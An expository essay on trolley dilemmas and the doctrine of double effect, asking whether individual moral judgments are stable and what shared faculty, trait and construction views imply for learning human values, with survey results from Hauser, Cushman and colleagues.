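# Are human moral judgments stable? Individual differences in trolley dilemmas and what they mean for learning human values

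## Trolley cases, double effect and the meanings of "stable"

Trolley cases are short invented stories in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone does something that will kill one person instead. They are a type of sacrificial dilemma, a case in which harming one person would save several others. Philosophers devised them to test principles about killing and saving. Psychologists later put them into questionnaires, assuming that they could learn something about a person's values from the answers.

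That assumption is less safe than it looks. Suppose Ruth and Tom both read that a trolley is heading for five workmen, and that a bystander can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Ruth says the bystander should throw the switch, and Tom says he should not. A week later they read the same story again. Ruth repeats her answer, and Tom now agrees with her. Tom's two answers don't settle what he values. He may have thought about it and changed his mind, he may have no settled view and have picked a side each time, or he may hold two convictions of about equal strength, so that a passing mood decides his answer. Ruth's repeated answer doesn't settle much about her values either, since she might be applying a principle or just remembering what she ticked last time. The example raises three separate questions: how much of their disagreement is a lasting difference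 between two people, how much is change or noise within one of them, and whether they share some underlying principle.

### The switch, the footbridge and the loop

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, introduced the original trolley case, in which the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one man on the second. She compared him with a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages, who can stop the riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases exchange one life for five. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but that most of us would be appalled by the judge's plan. She explained the difference by arguing that our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them. The driver will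 injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would be injuring one man in order to help others.

The puzzle got its name from Thomson (1976), in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*. She asked why Edward, a trolley driver, may turn his trolley when David, a transplant surgeon, may not cut up one healthy person for the organs that would save his five patients. To challenge Foot, she added a case in which Frank is a passenger whose driver has died of shock. If Frank leaves the trolley alone, he fails to save five people but kills nobody, so on Foot's principle he may not turn it. Thomson thought that anyone who says Edward may turn the trolley will say the same of Frank. She ran no survey, but wrote that "One's intuitions are, I think, fairly sharp on these matters". *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*, a set of lecture notes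 on moral psychology, separates two easily confused questions: why Edward may turn the trolley, and why people judge that he may.

Nine years later, *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) replaced the passenger with a bystander who happens to be strolling by the track and sees a switch. This is the switch case as Ruth and Tom read it, in which diverting the trolley saves five people and kills one as a side effect.

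The footbridge case has the same numbers but a different method. You are standing on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man who is leaning on the railing. If you shoved him, he would fall in front of the trolley and his bulk would stop it. Everyone Thomson asked about this case told her that the shove would be wrong.

Her loop case changes the switch case by extending the side track so that it curves round and rejoins the main line. A trolley sent down either branch would then come round to whoever is on the other, unless it was stopped. The one man is heavy enough to stop it by himself. The five are thin, but their bodies together would also stop it, so if the trolley goes straight on, it kills them and never reaches him.

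### Double effect, condition by condition

Many philosophers have explained the contrast between switch and footbridge by the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, causing harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when it would be wrong to intend the same harm as a means or an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man defending himself may strike a blow that kills, provided he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The entry also quotes Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, which requires an act to meet four conditions.

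The act itself must be good or at least morally neutral. Throwing a switch is neutral, but shoving a man off a bridge is more doubtful. Anyone who thinks the shove is wrong in itself can condemn it on this condition alone, without considering intentions.

The agent must also intend the good effect and not the bad one. Foot illustrates this by supposing that the man on the narrow track survives by clinging to the side of the tunnel. The driver would not then jump down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge, however, needs his victim to die, and would have to kill him some other way if the hanging failed. The bystander at the switch is like the driver, and would be glad to find the side track empty. The person on the footbridge needs the trolley to hit the heavy man, so the plan fails if he rolls clear.

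Mangan also requires that the good effect not come about by means of the bad one, and this condition distinguishes the two trolley cases most clearly. In the switch case, the five are safe once the trolley leaves their track, whether or not anyone is on the other one, whereas in the footbridge case they are safe only because a man's body stops the trolley. Mangan's remaining condition, a proportionately grave reason for allowing the harm, cannot distinguish the cases, since in both one person dies and five are saved.

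Meeting the conditions takes more than a lack of bad intent. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous, and who were murderers even though the deaths were no part of their plan. The doctrine also permits some harms done as a means, such as a surgeon's amputation. Catholic tradition treats the ban on killing an innocent person for a good end as absolute. Secular versions can be looser and require only a stronger justification when the harm is a means, so someone who accepts double effect can approve of the shove if enough lives depend on it. Psychologists call any approval of sacrificing one to save more a "utilitarian" answer, whatever moral theory the person giving it holds.

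An old difficulty is whether someone who pushes the man off the footbridge intends his death. The pusher needs only something heavy on the track and would be delighted if the man got up afterwards and walked away, so he could claim that the death was a side effect. Foot imagined potholers trapped in a cave with water rising because their fat leader is stuck in its mouth. They use dynamite to free themselves and plead that they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces". She believed that defenders of the doctrine of double effect would rightly reject this plea, but would then struggle to say how close to the aim a harm must be to count as part of it. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something in order to gain from that involvement. This test counts against the shove but not the switch, though the Stanford Encyclopedia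 of Philosophy finds no clear resolution of the general problem.

### Why the loop is hard for the doctrine

Thomson offers a rough test for whether an agent uses one person to save five others. He does not use the one if he could still have saved the five had the one vanished just before he acted. The bystander at the ordinary switch passes this test, but the transplant surgeon fails it. In the loop case, the trolley would run round and hit the five from the other end if nobody on the side track stopped it, so the agent needs the man there just as the surgeon needs his donor. Someone who applies double effect in the obvious way must therefore forbid turning the trolley. Thomson thinks the agent may turn it. She grants that some people feel more discomfort about the loop, but cannot believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

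A defender of the doctrine can accept the result and say that the rail behind the workman matters because it makes his death the means of saving the five rather than a by-product. Or the defender can say that turning the trolley is still permissible because the agent intends only to get it away from the five, not to hit the man, even though the turn is worth making only because the man is in the way. The drawback of this second reply is that the story doesn't state the agent's intention, so two readers who hold the same principle may assume different intentions and disagree about the loop.

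Thomson's 1985 account set double effect aside. It holds that a bystander may redirect a threat already facing five people onto one person, as long as the means of redirecting it do not themselves infringe that person's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights, but moving a trolley from one track to another infringes nobody's, so the account permits the switch and the loop and forbids the push. Foot, who had once found the arguments for double effect conclusive, had also moved away from it. Neither of the philosophers who supplied these cases thought that the doctrine explained them. A person who approves of the switch but not the push has therefore not shown that they hold it, and experiments are needed to find out whether people do.

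### Four things "stable" can mean

Philosophers who base theories on verdicts about cases need those verdicts to be stable. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) counts a moral judgment as evidence for a principle only if competent judges have made the same judgment on similar cases at other times and places. He discards a judgment if the judges decide one way one day and another way the next, or if a third of them decide one way, a third the opposite way, and the rest cannot say.

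Rawls's requirement covers both consistency over time and agreement between people, and one can hold without the other. Ruth gives the same answer in both weeks, while Tom changes his. If Tom had said no both times, each of them would have been consistent, but they would still have disagreed.

A judgment can also be stable or unstable when only the wording changes. A shift caused by something that should not matter morally, such as wording, is called a framing effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* explains this with a problem written by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. A second version describes the same outcomes as deaths, so that 400 people will die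 for certain under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. If everyone in a population always took the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and always took the gamble when they were described as deaths, their answers would be the same from week to week and from person to person, and a researcher who never varied the wording would think them completely stable.

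Whether an outcome is described as "200 saved" or "400 die" clearly should not affect a moral judgment, but it is harder to say whether the loop should. Thomson sees the extra track as close to a mere detail of presentation, while a strict defender of double effect thinks it changes what the agent does to the man. If Ruth approves of turning the trolley in the switch case but not in the loop case, Thomson will call her inconsistent and the defender of double effect will call her careful.

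Finally, a judgment may or may not survive reflection, and Thomson is the best example. She held in print in 1976 and again in 1985 that someone who is not the driver may turn the trolley, but in 2008 she took it back. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, describes her as despairing of a solution to the trolley problem and then arguing that it needs none, because we were wrong to think the turn permissible. In the case she used, according to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, the bystander can also send the trolley down another track, where it will kill the bystander himself. The argument is that someone who would not sacrifice his own life is in a poor position to sacrifice the workman's. She had held her earlier judgment for years, and most people she knew of shared it. If she was right in 2008, neither its steadiness nor its popularity was a sign that it was correct.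 A study that only compared her answers on two dates would also count her change of mind as instability, even though it was not noise.

### Variation between people and within a person

Suppose four people rate the switch case from 0 (the bystander certainly should not turn the trolley) to 10 (he certainly should), and rate it again a week later. The table shows their first ratings and three possible sets of second ratings.

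| | Week 1 | Week 2, everyone steady | Week 2, ratings reshuffled | Week 2, some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bill | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Cleo | 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Dan | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Correlation with week 1 | | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| People who crossed the midpoint | | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Every column holds the same four numbers, so the average and spread are the same too. A researcher who asked only once would see a group divided over the switch case but could not tell which of the three situations applied. When everyone is steady, all the variation is between people. Ann is against turning the trolley and Dan is for it in both weeks. When the ratings are reshuffled, the first week's ratings don't help predict the second's. The group looks just as divided each week, but the ratings show no lasting division.

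The correlation between the two weeks, which psychologists call the test-retest correlation, measures how well people keep their places relative to one another, not how many change their verdict. In the last column all four people gave a different number and the correlation fell to 0.6, yet nobody made a reversal, meaning a move from "should not" to "should" or back. Bill and Cleo each make one in the reshuffled column. The figures also don't show why an answer changed. Bill's move from 4 to 8 might follow a week's argument with a friend, or it might equally be response noise, meaning variation in his answers that reflects no change in what he values.

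### Moral judgments as evidence

Both kinds of variation cause problems in ethics and in value learning. The usual method in ethics is reflective equilibrium, a descendant of Rawls's 1951 procedure, in which one works back and forth between judgments about cases and general principles, revising either until they fit together. If Tom says no one week and yes the next for no reason, a principle that fits his first answer conflicts with his second, and he has no basis for choosing between the answers. If he and Ruth are each steady but opposed, both may reach coherent positions with different principles. Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, judgments or statements, usually so that a machine can act on the result. Asking Tom the same question many times would average out random noise in his answers, but repeated questions would not resolve a steady disagreement,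 and the midpoint between two opponents is a view that neither holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an autonomous vehicle designer who treats the permission to turn the trolley as a precedent for swerving, and asks whether people's judgments about such abstract cases are reliable. Rawls's 1951 procedure would rule out the designer's precedent because it excludes every judgment on a hypothetical case. Rawls preferred cases that are likely to arise in ordinary life, on which people have had some chance to reflect.

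## Three views of moral judgment and the case for each

Ruth and Tom disagreed about the switch, and a week later Tom changed his answer. One explanation is that they share a moral faculty and Tom misapplied it the first time. Another is that Ruth is less averse than Tom to harming one person for the sake of others, and will still be in ten years. A third is that neither had a view about runaway trolleys until they were given a questionnaire, and each made up an answer on the spot. Researchers have defended all three explanations, and each implies a different account of Ruth's and Tom's values.

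### A shared moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, thinks people judge acts much as they judge sentences. Any English speaker can tell that "threw the bystander switch the" is wrong, but few could state the rule it breaks. The linguist Noam Chomsky explained this ability with a mental grammar, a system of rules that children acquire with little teaching and adults use without noticing. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, used Chomsky's concepts and models to describe moral knowledge. In a lecture, Mikhail (2017) described moral judgment as an unconscious computation that is innate, shared by the whole species and inaccessible to introspection.

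Mikhail's first argument is that people must be working from general principles, because they can quickly judge a story they have never met before, and nobody has memorised a rule about trolleys. His second is about how children acquire those principles. Parents tell children not to hit, but seldom explain the difference between harming someone as a means and harming someone as a side effect. If children draw that distinction anyway, Mikhail argues, part of it must be innate. This argument depends on how much a child can learn from a few examples. Shaun Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that a child who hears only about people doing forbidden things, and never about people letting them happen, can reasonably conclude that the rule covers doing but not allowing. A good learner may therefore need less innate knowledge than Mikhail supposes.

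A moral grammar has to turn the words of a story into a verdict, but the stories leave a lot out. The footbridge story, for example, never mentions assault or says what the pusher intends. On Mikhail's account, the reader fills in the missing information in stages. The reader first puts the events in order, works out what causes what, and sorts the effects into good and bad. Next, the reader infers the agent's plan, including his goal, the means he needs, and what he merely foresees. Unless the story suggests otherwise, the reader assumes that he is trying to do some good. Finally, the reader checks the plan against a few prohibitions that resemble old legal ones, such as those on killing and on battery (touching someone harmfully without consent), and uses something like double effect to decide whether the act is permissible anyway. Mikhail starts from this analysis rather than from brain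 scans because he follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who warned against drawing conclusions about the mind's procedures from the brain before knowing what information the mind has to handle.

Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, recommend drawing the agent's plan as an "act tree", in which the steps that lead to the goal form the trunk and side effects branch off it. In the switch case, the trunk runs from throwing the switch, through turning the trolley, to saving the five, and the workman's death is on a branch. In the footbridge case, the trunk runs from the shove, through the collision between man and trolley, to the rescue. Mikhail classes the shove and the collision as battery and argues that, because the pusher intended them, they are enough to condemn the plan even if he claims that he never intended the death.

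Mikhail's action tree can explain a person's verdict only if the person builds the tree before reaching the verdict. Knobe, in *Action trees and moral judgment*, reports experiments in which people's moral judgments seemed to alter the tree. Someone who already finds the shove repugnant may count more of its results as intended, in which case the verdict has partly shaped the tree that Mikhail uses to explain it.

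Mikhail also takes from Chomsky the distinction between competence, which is what speakers know about their language, and performance, which is what they say or accept on a given occasion, when they may be tired, distracted or limited by memory. "The workman the trolley the bystander turned hit died" obeys the rules of English, yet most readers reject it because they lose track of who did what. Tom may have made a similar slip by missing the line about the side track, imagining that the workman could jump clear, or worrying about looking callous. His reversal would then reflect only his performance, and he and Ruth could have had the same competence throughout. The distinction is reasonable but easy to abuse, since a theorist can attribute any inconvenient answer to performance. Calling an answer a slip should require independent evidence, such as Tom withdrawing it once somebody points out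 what he missed.

People could share a moral faculty and still reach different verdicts. In *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2007) defend the thesis that all humans have a moral faculty, which produces judgments from the causes and consequences of actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in Chomsky's account of language, the basic structure is innate and culture supplies the remaining settings, so one faculty yields many languages. It accordingly treats the moral version as a mixture of innate and cultural elements. Mikhail asks on one of his slides how far moral grammars can differ.

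### The argument that complex minds must be alike

Evolutionary theory offers a more general reason to expect a shared faculty. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that complex adaptations must be nearly universal in any sexually reproducing species. A complex adaptation is a useful feature, such as a wing, that needs many genes working together. Evolution assembles these genes one at a time. If gene B helps only those who also carry gene A, selection favors B only weakly until A is common.

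Yudkowsky imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried by a tenth of the population. If people inherit them independently, the chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so the genes rarely help their carriers and selection will not spread them. If nine-tenths of people carried each gene, the chance would be 0.9⁶, about 53 per cent, and at 99 per cent it would be about 94 per cent. So by the time an adaptation has become complex, nearly everyone has some version of it. One bird may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky applies this argument to the human brain. If the moral grammar is as complex as Mikhail thinks, and if evolution built it, almost everyone should have one.

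The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby had made the case at greater length eighteen years earlier, in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990). They separate a person's innate psychology from the manifest psychology that others can observe, much as geneticists separate genes from visible traits. The same innate programme can produce very different results in different surroundings, but only within limits. Diet decides whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, for example, but it cannot turn her into another species. Ruth and Tom could likewise have started with the same innate moral psychology and come to differ because of how they grew up.

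Tooby and Cosmides accept that people also differ genetically, but argue that sexual reproduction would break up any large set of genes for a different design, because each child gets a new mixture of genes from two parents. In their view, inherited differences are mostly differences of degree in the parts of a shared design. Some come from random mutation, and others are by-products of the protection from disease that people gain by differing biochemically from their neighbours.

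None of this establishes that people share their moral principles. In the discussion below his essay, Yudkowsky accepts that his rule does not hold for memes, ideas that people pass on to one another, because people can change many parts of an idea at once. If people use their general intelligence to learn double effect from those around them, the evolutionary argument supports only a shared intelligence, and the principle itself could vary. One reader of the essay also challenged the biology, pointing out that if only a fifth of the population carries gene A, gene B can still spread, though more slowly, provided it does no harm without A. Another remarked that what everyone shares can't settle a moral disagreement, because both sides have it.

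If there is a shared faculty, Ruth's values are the principles in her moral competence, including some that she can't state and sometimes misapplies. Someone who wanted to learn them should work like a linguist, comparing pairs of stories that differ in a single feature and looking for rules that reproduce the verdicts people find obvious. Asking Ruth to explain herself would be less useful, because she can't observe herself applying the rules. The investigator wouldn't need to question many people about a clear case, just as a linguist needs few informants to learn that English puts "the" before the noun. But Ruth may disown a principle she plainly uses, as Thomson disowned her verdict on the switch, and we couldn't tell from a description of Ruth's competence whether she was right to do so.

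### Moral outlook as a trait

If a researcher asks a hundred people about the footbridge case, a few will probably approve of the push. Mikhail could explain their answers as slips or as the result of unusual cultural settings. A personality psychologist would rather check whether the same people also approve of other harms for the greater good, and whether they still do a year later. If so, their approval reflects a trait, a lasting disposition that shows in a person's average behavior.

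A trait theorist doesn't expect any single answer to a dilemma to be reliable, just as a sociable person still spends some evenings alone. Charles Spearman and William Brown worked out in 1910 how quickly the noise cancels out as answers are added together. If people's answers to any two dilemmas correlate at *r*, their total scores on two sets of *k* dilemmas should correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.3 and ten dilemmas in each set, that is 3/3.7, or about 0.81. So Tom's answers could look almost haphazard one at a time, but enough of them could still place him quite accurately among other people. The formula assumes that all the dilemmas measure the same disposition equally well and that their errors are independent. If Tom answers all ten in one bad mood, the errors will not cancel.

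Moral foundations theory, developed by the social psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues, describes the lasting differences between people as differences in how much weight they give to several kinds of moral concern, or foundations. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (reverence for what is pure or sacred). Haidt compares them to taste receptors, because everyone detects the same few tastes but cuisines and favourite dishes differ. According to the theory, evolution prepares every child to respond to each foundation, and upbringing and temperament settle how much each one counts. Two people can therefore disagree about burning a flag without either being mistaken, because loyalty matters a lot to one and little to the other. The theory is less helpful for trolley dilemmas, where care is the main concern on both sides. The psychologist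 Kurt Gray doubts that the foundations are separate, and argues that people who condemn disloyalty or impurity do so because they see harm in it.

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Guy Kahane, Jim Everett, Brian Earp and colleagues (2018) argue that psychologists have treated two dispositions as one by calling both "utilitarian". Instrumental harm is a willingness to accept harming some people for a greater good, and impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's welfare, whether they are near or far. A thorough utilitarian would have both. But a man may approve of the push because a stranger's death doesn't trouble him much, and a woman who gives half her income to people abroad may refuse to push anybody. Sacrificial dilemmas therefore reveal something about willingness to harm but very little about generosity. Kahane and colleagues measure the two separately by asking people how far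 they agree with general statements, such as that a person must give up their own leg if nothing else will save someone's life in an emergency.

Traits like these need not come from genes, but anyone who thinks some of them do has to answer the evolutionary argument for unity. Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) answers it mainly by summarising *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. Cochran and Harpending concede that humans have probably had too little time in the last 50,000 years to evolve new complex adaptations, but argue that small changes can spread fast and have large effects. A Russian scientist needed only forty years to breed foxes that enjoyed human company. Nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene for digesting milk in adulthood 7,000 or 8,000 years ago, and about 80 per cent of people there have it now. Complex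 adaptations can also disappear much faster than they arise, as when fish in lightless caves lose their sight within a few thousand years.

These examples show that members of a species can come to behave differently while sharing one basic design, but not that this has happened to moral judgment. Breeders select far more intensely than nature usually does, and the ability to digest milk is not a mental trait. Cochran and Harpending's claims about inherited mental differences between human populations rest largely on conjecture about which traits past conditions favored, and other researchers strongly dispute them. The trait view doesn't depend on those claims, since people in a single town disagree about trolley dilemmas. It requires only that differences of degree can matter, and Tooby and Cosmides had already granted that people differ in degree. When a question allows only yes or no,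 a slightly stronger dislike of harming people can change the answer.

A trait theorist would say that Ruth's values are the weights she gives to avoiding harm, saving lives and so on across many situations. On this view, we should learn them by asking her about varied cases over weeks or months and averaging her answers, and do the same separately for Tom. The weakness of this view is that people don't endorse all their dispositions. A person can have a quick temper, or be hardly troubled by killing, and wish he were different.

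### Answers made up when someone asks

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that which of two simple bets people prefer can depend on whether they choose between the bets or put a price on each. Suppose one bet gives a 90 per cent chance of winning $10 and another gives a 10 per cent chance of winning $90, so that each is worth $9 on average. With bets of this sort, many people chose the likely win but put a higher price on the long shot. Economists have usually assumed that people come to a choice with their preferences already in place, but someone with a fixed ranking of the two bets would rank them the same way by either method. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who name a price start from the size of the prize and don't lower it enough for the odds, while people who choose give more weight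 to the odds.

Slovic (1995) argued in *The Construction of Preference* that people like the gambler often have no preference until they are asked. They build one while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question can produce a different preference. Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler compared this to the baseball umpire who says a pitch is neither a ball nor a strike until he calls it. Slovic didn't claim that every choice is like this. People already know that they like coffee, or that they would rather have more money than less. They are more likely to construct a preference when the choice is unfamiliar, or when it forces a trade-off between two things they care about.

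Tom has never stood beside a railway switch with lives depending on him, and the trolley case sets his conviction that one must not kill against his conviction that one should save people. He had both convictions before he read the case, but no fixed way to weigh one against the other. He comes up with a weighting as he answers, and it may differ from last week's if he has just watched a film about a rescue. Ruth's steady answers don't refute this account, since she may only be remembering her first one.

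In *Framing Moral Intuitions*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) argues from this kind of instability that moral intuitions need supporting argument. By a moral intuition he means a strong moral belief formed immediately, without reasoning. Some philosophers hold that people may rely on at least some of these beliefs without any argument, but Sinnott-Armstrong objects that framing effects are too common for that. He cites work by the psychologist Lewis Petrinovich and colleagues, who told some people that throwing the switch would result in one innocent person's death and others that it would save five. The outcomes were the same in both versions, but people's agreement with throwing the switch differed. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that a belief that changes with the wording is not responding to the morally important facts. Anyone who knows about such effects therefore needs a reason to think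 a particular intuition is sound, and so can no longer rely on the intuition alone.

Some moral beliefs hold up under any wording. Few people would approve of murder for fun, however the question was phrased. Sinnott-Armstrong can reply that this stability is evidence for the belief and so provides the kind of support he was asking for. But his argument is about what justifies a belief, and it establishes less about psychology. A shift of half a point on a rating scale could come from a solid value that people report with some bias, as when they misread a ruler by viewing it from the side. We would want to see that changes of wording reverse Tom's verdict, and that he has no steady leaning underneath, before concluding that he built his judgment on the spot.

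If judgments are constructed in this way, Tom's values are either the convictions he brings to the question or the judgment he would build from them under good conditions. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, advised researchers who ask the public to put a value on nature to act as architects, not archaeologists, by helping people build a view they can defend, since they may not already have a finished one. For a trolley case, this means trying several wordings, explaining the options, allowing time, and accepting "undecided" as an answer. But if asking the questions helps form Tom's values, whoever designs them influences what he ends up valuing, and could steer him without lying.

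### What each view predicts, and where they fit together

The views lead to different predictions that researchers can test. In the table, the double effect gap is the difference between people's approval of the switch and of the push.

| | Shared faculty | Lasting traits | Construction on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect gap | Nearly everyone, in every culture, accepts the switch more readily than the push | Some people show a wide gap and others little or none, in line with their other attitudes | The gap grows, shrinks or vanishes with wording and order |
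| Repeated answers | People repeat clear verdicts and withdraw slips | People keep their places relative to one another, especially in averages over many cases | People often reverse on unfamiliar cases, unless they remember what they said |
| Twins | Identical and fraternal twins share the same basic principle; genes affect at most how strongly they apply it | If the traits are partly genetic, identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins | On any single answer, twins of either kind are only a little more alike than strangers |
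| Conduct | Verdicts are a weak guide, since people can know that an act is wrong and still do it | Trait scores forecast behaviour over many situations | The situation forecasts behaviour better than earlier answers do |
| Reflection | People converge once they have cleared up facts and slips | People become more consistent but stay apart | Where people end up depends on which arguments they happen to meet |

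Twin studies can't detect a faculty that everyone inherits, because they measure only differences between people. Moral grammar could therefore be wholly innate even if genes explained none of the variation in people's answers. People could also have lasting traits even if everyone showed the double effect gap. Suppose Ruth rates the switch 8 out of 10 and the push 4, while Tom rates them 6 and 2. Both show a gap of 4 points, but Ruth is more willing to accept harm in each case.

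More than one view can therefore be partly right, and a small invented sum shows how. Suppose that people's leaning towards sacrificing the one depends on three things:

leaning = (concern per life × net lives saved) − aversion to the harm + passing influences

In this model, people approve of an action if their concern for the lives saved, minus their aversion to the killing, is above zero. Suppose Ruth and Tom each have a concern of 1 per life, and acting saves a net four lives. Ruth's aversion to killing someone as a side effect is 3 and Tom's is 3.9. They share the principle that harming someone as a means is worse, which adds 3 to each person's aversion. Ignoring temporary influences, Ruth's inclination to approve is 4 − 3 = 1 in the switch case and Tom's is 4 − 3.9 = 0.1. In the footbridge case, Ruth's is 4 − 6 = −2 and Tom's is 4 − 6.9 = −2.9.

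Suppose a gloomy mood lowers everyone's leaning by 0.3 in the first week and is gone by the second. Ruth's leaning is 0.7 and then 1, so she approves of the switch both times. Tom's goes from −0.2 to 0.1, so he says no and then yes. Both refuse to push the man in either week. They share a principle and differ in a lasting way, but Tom's answer also depends on his mood because his usual leaning is so close to the line between yes and no.

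Some researchers already hold mixed views like this. Haidt and Graham think everyone has the same moral foundations but weights them differently, and Tooby and Cosmides expect people to share one design and differ in degree. The strict versions of the three views are harder to combine. If some people have no extra aversion to harm as a means, they lack the principle, and a defender of the shared faculty has to explain why. The sum also assumes that Tom's aversion had a definite size before anyone asked about it, which Slovic would doubt for a story this strange. If a change of wording could move Tom by two or three points rather than 0.3, it would obscure the difference between him and Ruth, and there would be little reason to treat his aversion as a quantity that persists from week to week.

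## Is double effect a principle that people share?

In the invented sum, Ruth and Tom had the same extra aversion to harming someone as a means. Comparing the switch case with the footbridge case can't show whether real people have that aversion, because the two cases differ in too many other ways. The person who pushes the man off the footbridge uses his death to save the five, but also touches him, uses muscular force against him, and endangers someone who was safe. Anyone who condemns the push could be reacting to any of these features. Psychologists have therefore written pairs of stories that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature.

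### Taking away the shove

For *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues put four cases to visitors to a Harvard website between September 2003 and January 2004. About 5,000 people from 120 countries took part, with a strong bias towards English-speaking nationalities. The researchers compared only people's answers to the first case they read, so that one case could not influence the answer to another. Two of the cases were the classic switch and footbridge dilemmas, with a train passenger in place of the bystander at the switch. This comparison included 2,646 people. Among those who read about the passenger, 89 per cent said that it was morally permissible for her to turn the train. Among those who read about the footbridge, 11 per cent said that it was morally permissible for a man to shove another man off it.

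The other two cases were versions of Thomson's loop. In the loop case itself, the rescue depends on the one man's body stopping the train. In the blocked loop, a heavy object on the track behind the man would stop the train even if he weren't there.

In both the loop case and the blocked loop, a man dies and the agent only throws a switch, but in the blocked loop his death does not help save the others. Of the 2,612 people in this comparison, 72 per cent of those who read the blocked loop said it was permissible to turn the trolley, compared with 56 per cent of those who read the loop case.

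Removing the shove shrank the gap from 78 points to 16, which is still far too large to be chance in a sample of that size. The gap appeared in every group big enough to test, including men and women, Catholics, Protestants and people with no religion. It was 25 points among people who had studied moral philosophy (78 against 53 per cent), some of whom may have learned the distinction in class, and 13 points among those who had not (70 against 57).

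A year earlier, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) had tried a wider range of stories in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. They asked 332 people to rate each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, and the man's body slows it. In another, Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar down a side track, and the same lever happens to drop a man in front of it. On average, people rated Dennis's act half a point more permissible than Evan's. In a third story, Frank pushes the man by hand instead of using a lever, and people rated his act 1.07 points lower than Evan's, about twice the difference between Evan's and Dennis's.

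All six pairs that contrasted a means with a side effect differed in the direction that double effect predicts. The average differences ranged from 0.24 to 1.12 points, and five of the six were half a point or less.

### How many people draw the distinction

We can't tell from a gap between two groups how any one person would have answered both questions. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 72 would permit the turn in the blocked loop and 56 would permit it in the loop case. At most 56 can permit both, so at least 72 − 56 = 16 permit it only in the blocked loop. At least 72 + 56 − 100 = 28 must permit both, so at most 72 − 28 = 44 permit it only in the blocked loop.

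| Out of 100 people | Fewest who draw the distinction | Most who draw the distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Permit both | 56 | 28 |
| Permit only the blocked loop (side effect) | 16 | 44 |
| Permit only the loop (means) | 0 | 28 |
| Forbid both | 28 | 0 |

The right-hand column is hard to believe because it requires 28 people in 100 to apply double effect in reverse, permitting harm as a means but forbidding it as a side effect. If nobody does that, exactly 16 people in 100 give verdicts that follow the distinction. Even at the upper limit, most people's verdicts don't follow it, although the difference between the averages is reliable. But for the classic pair, the same arithmetic implies that between 78 and 89 people in 100 permit the switch and forbid the push.

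These limits apply only to verdicts, however, and a person can feel a difference that is too weak to change their verdict. Suppose that people's leanings towards turning the train form a bell curve, and that using the man as a means lowers everybody's leaning by 0.43 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely people differ). Approval would then fall from 72 to 56 per cent. Everyone would share the principle, but it would change the verdicts only of those who, like Tom, were already close to the line between approving and disapproving. The averages would be the same if about a sixth of people followed a strict rule and the rest gave the distinction no weight.

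In one of two tests that gave the same people both loops, Hauser and colleagues presented the stories in a single sitting. Only 5.8 per cent of people gave different verdicts. That is below the minimum of 16 per cent, so some people must have answered the second story differently from how they would have answered it alone. The researchers suspect that the stories looked so similar that people repeated their first answer. Perhaps some readers missed the heavy object. Others may have noticed it and decided that it didn't matter, just as Thomson thought the extra track didn't matter.

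The researchers also contacted people who had seen only one of the loops and whose answer fitted double effect, and sent them the other loop an average of 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 33 per cent permitted the turn in the blocked loop and forbade it in the loop case. The share in the whole sample is lower, because only 44 per cent of those who first read the loop case and 72 per cent of those who first read the blocked loop gave an answer that fitted double effect, an average of 58 per cent. If the two groups were equally large and equally likely to reply, the share would be about 0.33 × 0.58, or 19 per cent. That is near the bottom of the possible range, and some of these people may have changed their minds between the two answers instead of drawing a distinction.

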